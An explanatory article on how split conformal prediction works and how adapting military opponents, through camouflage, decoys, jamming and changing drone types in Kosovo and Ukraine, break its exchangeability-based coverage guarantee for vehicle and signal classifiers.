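# How an adapting adversary breaks the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction

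## What does split conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a set of possible answers. The user picks a probability, and the method sizes the sets so that they contain the right answer at least that often. For instance, a vehicle classifier might return "tank or self-propelled gun" for a blurred image and "truck" for a clear one. If the user picked 90%, about nine in ten of these sets will contain the right answer. The share of sets that contain the right answer is their coverage, and the probability the user picked is the nominal coverage.

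Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added split conformal prediction, a variant that needs less computation, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates recount in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The split variant is the most widely used and the one relevant here.

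A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each label, but these probabilities are often wrong, and usually overconfident, as Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022) note in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*. Conformal prediction addresses this problem without changing the network. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way of using a model that already predicts well rather than a new attempt to solve the prediction problem.

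The guarantee of split conformal prediction has one condition, exchangeability, which roughly means that cases in the field must come from the same source as the cases used to set the threshold. Defence researchers have begun to try the method on satellite and drone images, where the people being observed have good reason to break that condition.

### The procedure

A developer splits a set of labelled examples into two parts. The developer trains the classifier on one part in the usual way and keeps the other part, a calibration set of n examples, out of training.

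The developer then runs the trained classifier on each calibration example and computes a nonconformity score for the true label, which measures how badly that label fits the input according to the model. The simplest score is one minus the probability the model gives the label, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. If the classifier gives "tank" a probability of 0.93 on a picture of a tank, the score is 0.07.

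To set the threshold, the developer chooses a tolerated error rate α (0.10 for 90% coverage), sorts the n scores from smallest to largest, and takes the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The true label of a new input is unknown in deployment, so the system scores every possible label and returns those that score at or below the threshold as the prediction set.

The formula uses n+1 instead of n to add a small margin to the threshold. The share of calibration scores above a given threshold is only a noisy estimate of the true error rate, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a threshold that just meets the target on the calibration data does not quite guarantee it on new data. With 20 scores and α = 0.10, the correction moves the threshold from the 18th smallest score to the 19th. With eight scores and the same α, the formula calls for the ninth smallest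 score, which does not exist, so the prediction set must include every label to keep the guarantee.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an image classifier distinguishes tanks, self-propelled guns, armoured personnel carriers and trucks. Its developer has 19 calibration images and wants 90% coverage. The 19 scores, sorted, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.55, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.91. The rank is (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.72. One calibration image scores higher, and the classifier gave its true label a probability of 0.09.

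Now a new image arrives, and the classifier spreads its probability over the four labels:

| Label | Probability | Nonconformity score | At or below 0.72? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Self-propelled gun | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Truck | 0.09 | 0.91 | No |
| Armoured personnel carrier | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The prediction set contains "tank" and "self-propelled gun". In effect, the threshold keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.28. If "truck" gets 0.96 on an image, the set contains only "truck". If the probabilities are 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.22, the set is empty because no label reaches 0.28. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the empty set among the method's apparently nonsensical outputs, and notes that a set of all possible classes may be of little use to the application. Neither output is a malfunction. An empty set always misses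 the true label, and it counts towards the tolerated 10% of misses.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes another score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the label in question. On the image above, tank would score 0.55, self-propelled gun 0.86, truck 0.95 and armoured personnel carrier 1.00. The developer would have to score the calibration images in the same way, and would get a different threshold. The simple score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often, an imbalance the cumulative score is meant to reduce.

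### The guarantee

If the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, and no two scores tie, then

1 − α ≤ P(the prediction set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

For the vehicle recogniser, this puts coverage between 90% and 95%. The lower bound holds even if scores tie, but the upper bound rises by the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. This can matter if a small processor rounds its probabilities coarsely. For scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues also give the exact coverage, which is the rank divided by n+1. Here that is 18/20, or 90%.

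Exchangeability means that reordering the data, calibration and test cases together, leaves their joint probability unchanged. In a well-shuffled pack of cards, for example, any order of the 52 cards is as likely as any other. The cards are not independent, because dealing one changes what is left, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the usual one of independent draws from one distribution. For the recogniser, the 19 calibration images and the new one must be exchangeable, so that someone given the twenty scores in no particular order could do no better than chance at picking out the new one. The new score is then equally likely to hold any of the twenty ranks, which gives the 18/20.

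The condition applies only to the data, so the classifier can be of any kind, even a bad one. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets then contain a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the nominal coverage. The result also holds for a calibration set of any finite size, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

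A bad model produces larger prediction sets, and the guarantee does not limit their size. The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed its target, not how many labels the sets contain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a system that always returns every label has perfect coverage. A vehicle recogniser that did this would be worthless to an analyst, so a coverage figure means little without the average set size. For a given model, that size depends largely on the choice of score, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the most important decision in using the method.

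Coverage is also marginal, meaning that it is an average over all cases. If a procedure's sets always contain the truth for nine-tenths of cases and never for the remaining tenth, it has 90% coverage, even if that tenth is one class of vehicle. No method can guarantee the nominal coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* stresses that the probability applies to the algorithm and not to any particular prediction. An analyst who receives "tank or self-propelled gun" therefore cannot conclude that there is a 90% chance of one or the other in this image.

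The average is also taken over calibration sets, but a developer normally calibrates once and then keeps the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of long-run coverage across calibration sets. For 19 scores and α = 0.10, it is a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.90. Under that distribution, about 42% of calibration sets leave the user with coverage below 90%, and about 8% leave it below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration examples sufficient for most purposes, and with that many, coverage typically lands between 88% and 92%. The theorem still holds for 19 images, but the one system a user fields may have coverage well below 90%. Labelled pictures of an opponent's equipment may well be scarce, and this weakness exists before the opponent does anything.

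### Why it suits small military hardware

Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses all the labelled data for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the model for each trial label of each new case. For the recogniser, that means four training runs per image. In their *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, Nguyen, Barber and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for deep neural networks. The split variant avoids retraining by holding back some labelled data from training and using it for calibration. The device stores one extra number, the threshold, and makes one comparison per label. The developer needs only the model's score for each label, so the method also works on a classifier from an outside supplier whose internals the developer can't see.

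These properties matter most where computing power is limited. Cohen and colleagues worked on radio equipment, where devices at the edge of a network have to run simple models and there is little data for any particular configuration. One of their tasks was to recognise a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes information in the wave. Their application was civil communications, but electronic surveillance involves the same task. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), which is closer to the vehicle example, found that fairly small labelled samples and simple scores gave useful uncertainty estimates on aerial images. It also reported significant potential for compressed models on limited hardware. Temperature scaling, a common fix that softens a network's probabilities, did not reliably make the prediction sets smaller.

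The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, has worked on using the idea for surveillance. *The Uncertain Object* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024) applies conformal methods to software that finds objects in satellite and drone images. In the slides for their talk in Milan that September, *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images*, they motivate the work with Tyche, a 150 kg satellite that UK Space Command had launched on 16 August 2024. Tyche captures daytime images and video of the Earth's surface, processes data in orbit and has limited bandwidth. An analyst may therefore never see what its software discards, so it helps to know how often the software discards something real.

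The team chose YOLOv5 nano, a small off-the-shelf detector that needs little computing power and suits a light satellite. They trained one version on satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres and another on drone footage of floating objects. The plain method needs adapting because a detector does not choose one label from a list. YOLO proposes thousands of boxes per image, each with a confidence score, and its settings determine which boxes it keeps. Copley and colleagues chose those settings with conformal risk control, a generalisation that can limit errors other than a missing label. Here they used it to limit, among other things, the share of real objects that the detector fails to report.

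The tests on drone footage set the error rate α at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but those on satellite images set it at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so even the strictest satellite setting allowed the detector to miss three objects in ten. Both models gave some real objects scores close to zero. Detecting those objects would mean keeping many false boxes, and the team worried that false alarms would frustrate analysts. A separate test, with α at 0.2, adjusted the boxes so that they would contain the whole object. Many boxes hardly changed, but they could grow considerably where the underlying predictor was poor. With a weak model, conformal prediction usually keeps its guarantee by making less precise predictions.

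Copley and colleagues propose using conformal methods in the verification and validation procedures for approving a model and releasing it into operational use. They also planned a tool for a wider assurance test framework and said they were working toward deploying the technique operationally. This matters for the question of an adapting opponent because an error rate from a calibration set would then be evidence in a release decision, made before anyone has tried to defeat the model.

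Later work is scattered. Copley co-edited the theme issue that Nguyen and colleagues introduce, which includes another paper by her and Hiett on using conformal tools to check the fidelity and diversity of synthetic images. The preface's list of the most prolific fields of application includes medicine, drug discovery, election forecasting and precision agriculture, but nothing specifically military. Çayli, Xiao and Wang (2026) use conformal prediction in detecting and locating drones by sound, for applications that include surveillance and security.

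*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the US Air Force, describes an alarm for test pilots. It should sound a quarter of a second before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe, and the user sets the share of unsafe flights on which it may fail to do so. The alarm's threshold comes from the same rank formula, applied to 50 simulated flights that became unsafe. Across ten such data sets and 500 simulated test flights, the method's miss rate stayed below the limit. But Feldman and colleagues assume that the real aircraft's unknown parameters are drawn from the same distribution that produced the calibration flights. They can ensure this in a simulator, and a real aircraft, unlike an adversary, does not choose its parameters to defeat the alarm.

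## Why does the guarantee need exchangeable data?

The short proof of the coverage guarantee uses exchangeability in only one step. The rest is counting, which works for any list of numbers, including scores from images that an adversary has tampered with.

### The rank argument

The vehicle recogniser has 19 calibration scores, and its threshold is the 18th smallest, 0.72. The score of the new image's true label brings the total to 20. Nobody using the recogniser in the field knows this score, but the prediction set contains the true label exactly when the score is at or below the threshold.

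Suppose no two scores tie. If the new score is at or below the threshold, at most 17 calibration scores are smaller, so its rank among the twenty is 18 or less. If it is above the threshold, at least 18 are smaller, so its rank is 19 or 20. A miss therefore means the new score is one of the two largest. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) calls such cases "strange". Any list of twenty different scores has exactly two strange cases, and in general there are at most α(n+1).

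If the twenty scores are exchangeable, each has the same chance of being strange. The twenty chances must add up to two, so each is 2/20, or 10%, including that of the new score. In general:

P(miss) = P(new score is strange) = average of P(score is strange) over all n+1 scores ≤ α(n+1)/(n+1) = α.

Only the step that replaces the new score's chance with the average chance uses exchangeability. That step fails when the new case comes from a different source than the calibration data. Suppose an opponent puts netting over every tank, and the classifier then gives the label "tank" almost no probability. The new score is now always the largest. The twenty chances still average 10%, but the new image's chance is 100% and each calibration image's is about 5%.

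Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, isolate the same step in another form of the proof. Given the twenty scores in no particular order, the probability that a certain one belongs to the new image is the total probability of all orderings that put it last, divided by the total probability of all orderings. Exchangeability makes every ordering equally probable, so the fraction is 19!/20!, or 1/20. Without exchangeability the fraction is still defined, and Prinster and colleagues prove that a version of the method weighted by such fractions is valid for any joint distribution with a density. In its general form, the user has to know that density and add up 20! terms, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, for twenty images. They also derive practical versions for shifts that an algorithm causes by choosing its own next data point, but these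 require the user to know how the algorithm chooses, and an opponent does not supply that information.

The proof requires exchangeable scores, and exchangeable images give exchangeable scores if the developer trained the classifier on separate data. A developer could break exchangeability without an adversary by calibrating on the training images. The classifier would probably fit those images too well, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, and the threshold would come out too low.

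### Exchangeability, independence and trends

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data, like the pack of cards, need not be independent. Another example is drawing images without replacement from an archive of 100, 30 of which show tanks. The chance that the second image shows a tank is 29/99 if the first did and 30/99 if it did not, so the draws are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because "tank, then something else" has the same probability as "something else, then tank", and any longer sequence has the same probability as each of its reorderings. A developer who draws 20 images this way, calibrates on the first 19 and tests on the last therefore gets the full guarantee.

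The guarantee can fail for a series with a trend, even if its cases are independent. If scores tend to rise over time, the latest one is more likely than the others to be the largest. If the trend is so steep that every score exceeds all earlier ones, the new score always ranks 20th and coverage is zero. A steep enough downward trend would give 100% coverage.

Barber and colleagues show the effect on electricity records from two Australian states between 1996 and 1999. They used full conformal prediction, with a target of 90%, to predict how much electricity passed between the states at 3,444 points in time. Coverage was 85.2% with the records in time order and 89.9% after random shuffling, which changed only their order. The loss of coverage came mainly in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier.

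Geography can have the same effect as time. In another test, Barber and colleagues used data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 other American counties. Coverage was 74.3% against a target of 90%, even though there was no adversary.

The shuffled electricity data also resemble a common laboratory test. A developer who shuffles an archive of images and splits it into calibration and test sets makes the two sets exchangeable. Coverage on the test set will then be close to 90%, regardless of what is happening in the field. Conformal prediction is often called "distribution-free", which can mislead here. Prinster and colleagues point out that the term means the method makes no assumptions about the form of the distribution, not that it is robust to a change of distribution.

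### Coverage after a shift

Once the developer has fixed the threshold, a simple formula gives the coverage on new data. Let F_new(t) be the share of new cases whose true label scores at or below t. Then

coverage after the shift = F_new(threshold).

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) derives this for new cases that are independent of the calibration set. The threshold still comes from the old data, but the scores follow a new distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) notes that any kind of shift affects the guarantee only through the scores. Snow, new paint and a different mix of vehicles therefore reduce coverage by the same amount if each moves the same share of true-label scores above the threshold.

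To apply the formula, suppose the field images are like the 19 calibration images, except that every true-label score changes by the same amount (staying between 0 and 1). The threshold stays at 0.72.

| Change in true-label scores | Images covered, out of 19 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 0.20 | 19 | 100% |
| No change | 18 | 95% |
| Rise by 0.10 | 16 | 84% |
| Rise by 0.30 | 14 | 74% |
| Rise by 0.71 | 0 | 0% |

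A rise of 0.10 doesn't matter for an image with a score of 0.07, since the classifier still gives the true label a probability far above the 0.28 it needs. But the same rise pushes the images at 0.64 and 0.72 over the threshold. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, gives an exact identity for the coverage lost to a worst-case attacker. The loss equals the share of cases whose scores start at or below the threshold and that the attacker can raise above it. Li also notes that coverage can collapse entirely if the attack drives the probability of the true label close to zero.

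At the other extreme, a change that does not affect the true-label scores does not reduce coverage, however different the images look. Li proves a strong version of this for intrusion detectors, which sort network traffic into types of attack. If the score depends only on features that the attacker cannot affect, every prediction set stays the same, even if the attacker knows the threshold and the true label. In Li's tests, restricting the detector to such features reduced accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points. A tank's owner controls its paint, netting, heat and position, so it is hard to see which features would remain for recognising it.

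The formula concerns only the true label. If the scores of wrong labels fall while those of true labels do not change, coverage stays the same but the prediction sets grow. An opponent who makes every vehicle look a little like every other could therefore make the sets useless to an analyst without lowering coverage.

Ramos and colleagues calculate how fast coverage falls as errors grow when a system predicts a number, such as the range to a vehicle, and its score is the size of the error. They assume the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. If errors in the field are 10% larger than in calibration, coverage falls by about three percentage points from 90%. Their formula gives about 59% if the errors double and 99.9% if they halve, so the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Barber and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether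 coverage will be too high or too low.

### Bounds on the loss

It may still be possible to bound the loss of coverage without knowing F_new. The standard tool is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Barber and colleagues use it to repair the broken step of the rank argument. Imagine swapping the new case with calibration case i. If the swap barely changes the joint distribution of the scores, the new score can be strange only slightly more often than score i. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the full list of scores and the list after this swap. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

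coverage gap ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n+1).

The bound holds without assumptions about the data, and if the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero. The bound can be small even when the data are clearly not exchangeable. In one example, the labels are coin flips whose probability of heads alternates between ½ + ε and ½ − ε, for a small ε. A long enough sequence of these flips is easy to distinguish from any exchangeable sequence, but the bound still limits the loss of coverage to 4ε.

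Barber and colleagues also let the user give less weight to calibration cases that are less like the new one, such as older cases. Suppose each case counts 0.99 times as much as the next more recent one, and the distribution changed abruptly k cases ago. The coverage gap is then at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% after 100 cases and 5% after 300. In simulations with two abrupt changes, this kind of weighting raised average coverage from 83.5% to 88.4%. But the user needs labels for the cases since the change, and if an opponent changes tactics again before the user has labelled a few hundred, the user has to start collecting them again.

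A simpler bound applies when the threshold is fixed and the new case is independent of the calibration set. "The score is at or below 0.72" is a single event. Its probability under the new distribution cannot differ from its probability under the old one by more than the largest difference over all events. Hence

coverage gap ≤ total variation distance between old and new true-label scores.

Li derives this result, as do Correia and Louizos. If the distance is 0.3, coverage is still at least 60%. Barber and colleagues give a simplified formula for independent cases that has an extra factor of two. At the same distance, with 19 calibration images, it allows a coverage gap of up to 57 percentage points. However, their result also covers calibration cases whose distributions differ from one another.

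Even the simpler bound can be far too pessimistic. If all 19 scores in the example rose by 0.005, only the image at 0.72 would cross the threshold. But no new score would match an old one, so the total variation distance between the two lists would be 1, and the bound would allow a complete loss of coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives generally tighter bounds based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares distributions only by the probability that a score is at or below each value t. In the example, this distance is 1/19, which equals the coverage lost.

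None of these bounds can be calculated in advance against an unknown opponent, because each depends on the distribution of the new scores. To estimate that distribution directly, the developer would need labelled images of the opponent's future behaviour. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the two densities. One of their alternatives works with unlabelled data, but it also needs data from after the change. Before the change, the only safe value for the distance is its maximum of 1, which allows a gap of up to 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

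Li points out that the loss of coverage observed when testing an attack gives only a lower limit on the distance, and only for that attack. One attack in Li's experiments reduced coverage by 19 points, so the distance for that attack was at least 0.19. A harmless attack gives a lower limit of about zero, and neither result limits what a stronger attacker could do. Barber and colleagues say that when new data bear no resemblance to the old, neither their bound nor any other method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

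### Bad luck with the calibration set

Coverage can fall below 90% even when the data are exchangeable, because the developer may have drawn a poor calibration set. Without a shift, coverage is F_old(threshold), where F_old is the distribution function of the calibration scores. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, applying F_old to them gives n independent, uniformly distributed numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, where k is the rank used for the threshold, so it follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. For the 19 images, this was Beta(18, 2). The distribution depends only on n and k, so it is the same for any classifier. When k is exactly (1−α)(n+1), the standard deviation of coverage is √(α(1−α)/(n+2)).

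| Calibration images | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance of coverage below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 0.066 | 20% | 0.08% |
| 30 | Beta(28, 3) | 0.052 | 15% | 0.005% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.009 | under 0.001% | practically zero |

With 19 calibration images, an unlucky draw could easily lower coverage to 80% or 85%, but it would lower coverage to 60% or less only about once in 1,200 calibration sets. With 999 images, 60% is more than 30 standard deviations below the mean, so something other than the calibration draw must have caused a fall that large.

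These figures describe long-run coverage, which an operator can only estimate from labelled field cases. With 50 cases, sampling error adds a standard deviation of about 0.04 to the estimate. Observed coverage of 84% would then be unremarkable even for a system with 999 calibration images, but 60% would still be far too low to plausibly attribute to chance.

The guarantee needs only exchangeable data, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the Beta distribution requires independent draws from one distribution. Frames from the same video clip are not independent. Ramos and colleagues find that when calibration data come in clusters of near-identical cases, the distribution of coverage depends on the number of clusters, not the number of cases. In their model, 950 frames from 19 clips of 50 frames each give the same Beta(18, 2) distribution as 19 separate images. A developer who counted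 frames would expect a standard deviation of about 0.01 and could mistake low coverage that arose by chance for a distribution shift.

To guard against an unlucky calibration set, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to choose a slightly higher threshold, so that coverage reaches the target for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 999 calibration images, using the 912th smallest score instead of the 900th gives a 90% chance that coverage is at least 90%. Nineteen images are too few for this, because even with the largest score as the threshold, coverage falls below 90% for about 14% of calibration sets.

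More calibration data from the old distribution does not help against a shift. Ramos and colleagues show that a shift moves the whole Beta distribution of coverage, while a larger calibration set only narrows it. If errors in the field have doubled in size, a system calibrated on 999 cases will have coverage very close to 59%, and one calibrated on 100,000 cases will be closer still.

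## What do military opponents change in the data?

Opponents decide which vehicles appear and how they look, and they can interfere with what reaches the sensor. Any of these can change the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and with it the distribution of scores, even though an opponent cannot change the threshold or the calibration set.

### Two ways to split the distribution

Let x be an input, such as an image or a recorded radar signal, and y its true label. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

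p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

The joint distribution of images x and labels y can be written as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y). The first form matches the classifier's task, since p(x) is the probability of seeing image x and p(y | x) is the probability that it shows a tank, a truck or something else. The second form is closer to what an opponent does. Sending more vehicles of one class changes p(y), and altering how a class looks changes p(x | y).

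Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x), and label shift changes p(y) but not p(x | y). An opponent has no reason to keep either conditional distribution fixed.

The two kinds of shift can also coincide. If each image could come from only one class, sending more trucks just makes truck images more common, which is both label shift and covariate shift. If some images could come from either class, sending more trucks is label shift but not covariate shift, because it changes how likely those images are to show a tank. Suppose one in ten tank images and one in ten truck images show the same dark blur at the edge of a wood. With equal numbers of tanks and trucks, half of the blurs are tanks. With nine trucks for every tank, only one blur in ten is a tank, although neither vehicle looks any different.

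| Act | Nearest kind of shift | Why it may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving at night or under cover | Covariate shift | Different vehicles may look alike in the dark, and if mainly tanks move at night, the mix changes too |
| Fielding a different mix of vehicles | Label shift | New models within a class change how the class looks |
| Deploying decoys | Label shift, if the calibration set contains similar decoys | Without them, an image that always meant "tank" now sometimes means "decoy" |
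| Adding nets or armour | Covariate shift, if the vehicle is still recognisable | The calibration set may contain nothing similar |
| Changing a radar's waveform | Covariate shift, if only one type of radar uses the new signal | The signal may be entirely new, or may imitate another radar |
| Jamming | Neither | Noise makes different classes look alike, and some inputs never arrive |
| Perturbing inputs against a particular model | Covariate shift, if the true label is still clear | The new inputs depend on the model, and the calibration set contains none |

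### Nets, reflectors and decoys

Camouflage changes how a class looks, so it is not label shift, even if the opponent camouflages only tanks. It is covariate shift only if the image still determines the label. Suppose an opponent has 100 tanks and 100 trucks, and nets so thick that either vehicle becomes the same shapeless mound. If the opponent nets 80 tanks and 20 trucks, a mound is a tank 80% of the time, but if it nets 20 tanks and 80 trucks, a mound is a tank only 20% of the time. The mounds look the same in both cases, so p(y | x) now depends on how many of each vehicle the opponent chose to net, which can't be seen in an image of a mound.

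With thinner nets, a good analyst might still tell the vehicles apart, and the change would be covariate shift. The usual correction for covariate shift may not help much, because it gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones, and a calibration set without netted vehicles contains no such images.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested a comparable modification on radar images. They simulated a metal reflector about a foot wide at the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision, which measures how well it locates and names vehicles, fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%. The images therefore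 still contained enough information to identify the vehicles, as covariate shift requires, but the original model had not learned to use it.

Decoys can change which label is correct for an image. Suppose every tank-shaped image in the calibration set shows a real tank, and the opponent then sets out two good decoys for every three tanks. A tank-shaped image now shows a real tank only 60% of the time. If "decoy" is not one of the classifier's labels, every decoy counts as a miss, because even the largest prediction set cannot contain the right answer.

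Researchers have studied attacks on particular models extensively, but such attacks may appeal less to an army. Zhang and colleagues designed patterned patches with full knowledge of three detectors. The patches cut detection to nearly zero when added digitally to images, but on a real Jeep filmed from a drone, they stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet. The team concluded that an opponent often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide.

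### Kosovo, 1999

During NATO's 78-day bombing campaign in 1999, Serbian forces kept changing how they operated. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes 28 combat missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft. On 8 April, Haun destroyed a self-propelled gun in a small convoy, the only time in the war that Haun attacked a moving vehicle. The Serbs adjusted by moving at night, under cloud or in civilian vehicles. Haun recalls that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days.

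When an opponent switches to civilian vehicles, the kind of shift depends on the labels. If a recogniser labels vehicles by type, a car full of soldiers is still a car, and the switch means fewer tanks and more cars, which is label shift. If it labels them as military or civilian, the same picture of a car can now have a different correct label, so p(y | x) has changed.

On 12 May, Haun found a long metal barn with fresh earthworks beside it and heavy-equipment tracks leading to it. A drone had seen Serbian vehicles entering a similar building the day before, and intelligence had placed tanks in the area. Haun and two Turkish F-16s bombed the barn. When Haun visited in 2010, the family who owned it told him the Serbs had kept tanks there but had removed them the day before the attack. The family had then moved in their tractor, their car and 60 sheep. The earthworks and tracks were genuine,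 but they no longer meant that tanks were inside. In Haun's experience, intelligence more than six hours old was unlikely to lead to a successful strike.

The Serbs also used decoys, and accounts of how well these worked differ. Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* quoted a former alliance commander who said that NATO had hit a lot of them. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that pilots had mostly recognised them, according to Business Insider. Haun writes that pilots at medium altitude struggled to tell decoys from real targets and often bombed anything that looked like a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), whose author had worked as a consultant to the US Air Force on the campaign, reports that NATO's review counted 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes, or about 2%. The review left out about half of the pilots' reports because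 it could not confirm them, and decoys may have been more common among those.

Even the number of real vehicles hit was in dispute. The Serbian army said 13 tanks and self-propelled guns were hit, the Pentagon first estimated 120, and NATO's later review put the number at 93. Anyone labelling images from the campaign for a new calibration set would have had the same trouble deciding what each one showed.

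### Ukraine, 2022–2026

*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), testimony to a US House subcommittee, gives several estimates of how quickly opponents adapt in the war in Ukraine. Patt credits them to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. A new weapon works at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures appear. A radio lasts about three months before its users must reprogram or replace it. Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the rate was 6%.

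Patt does not explain how these figures were measured, so they are only a rough guide. The Excalibur case also involved jamming rather than a mistaken classifier, but it shows how quickly a performance figure can become obsolete. A figure of 70% that was correct at the start would have been 64 points too high six weeks later.

Jamming encourages opponents to change their signals. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) notes that Russia was the first to use small attack drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which resist jamming. These drones need no radio link to their pilots, so a recogniser that works from radio control signals receives no input from them. If the developer measures coverage only on the signals received, coverage could stay at 90% while more and more drones go undetected.

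Russia's move from piston to jet engines in 2026 changed the mix of targets within a few months. In the spring, Ukraine greatly increased its use of interceptor drones, which had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). Russia responded with jet-powered attack drones, many of them versions of the Iranian-designed Shahed. It launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*, about 2,800 in August. The jets can fly at up to 600 km/h, more than three times as fast as the piston version (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*). This cut the time that mobile fire teams on the ground had to detect and engage a drone from about a minute to about six seconds.

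By mid-August, jet-powered drones made up as much as two thirds of the Shaheds launched, according to a Ukrainian air force spokesman cited in ForUA's *Рашисти змінюють тактику атак* (2026). Earlier estimates were about 20%. The same spokesman put Ukraine's interception rate at up to 95% for the older drones and about 60% for the jets. If both rates had stayed the same while the share of jets rose from 20% to 67%, the overall interception rate would have fallen from 88% to 72%. Label shift can lower average coverage in the same way, even if coverage within each class stays the same.

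How far the overall interception rate falls depends on whose figures are right. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports that President Zelensky gave average rates of 70% for standard drones and 57% for jets in large attacks. At those rates, the same change in the mix lowers the overall rate only from 67% to 61%. Interception also depends on guns and interceptors, so none of these figures measures how well anyone recognised the drones.

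If a classifier has separate labels for piston and jet Shaheds, the change would be mostly label shift. If one label covers both, the data for that class changes, because its typical member is now much faster and has a different engine. A detector that works by sound, like the one Çayli and colleagues studied, might need new recordings even though the correct label had not changed.

Ukraine adapted too. On 30 September it stopped 146 of 174 jets (84%) in twelve hours. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports an interception rate of 77.4% by early December, up from 50–60% in the summer. *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (Euromaidan Press) reports that Russia has also fitted some Shahed-type drones with jammers meant to disrupt the interceptors, though early results appear mixed. The jammers alter the drone and may also interfere with the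 sensors observing it.

### Wartime reserve modes

Armed forces also prepare changes in advance and keep them secret. Other countries record a radar's transmissions in peacetime, so its owner may use only some of its waveforms (patterns of frequency and pulse timing) and save the rest for war. The military term for such withheld settings and procedures is "wartime reserve modes", and its official US definition now comes from *JP 3-13.1*, the US joint publication on electronic warfare.

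A developer who calibrates a radar recogniser on peacetime recordings will therefore have no examples of these reserve modes. Even ten million recordings will not include these modes, because the opponent has never transmitted them where anyone could record them. A larger sample would help if the modes were merely rare. If a signal makes up one in a thousand of an opponent's transmissions, the chance that 10,000 independent recordings all miss it is about 1 in 22,000.

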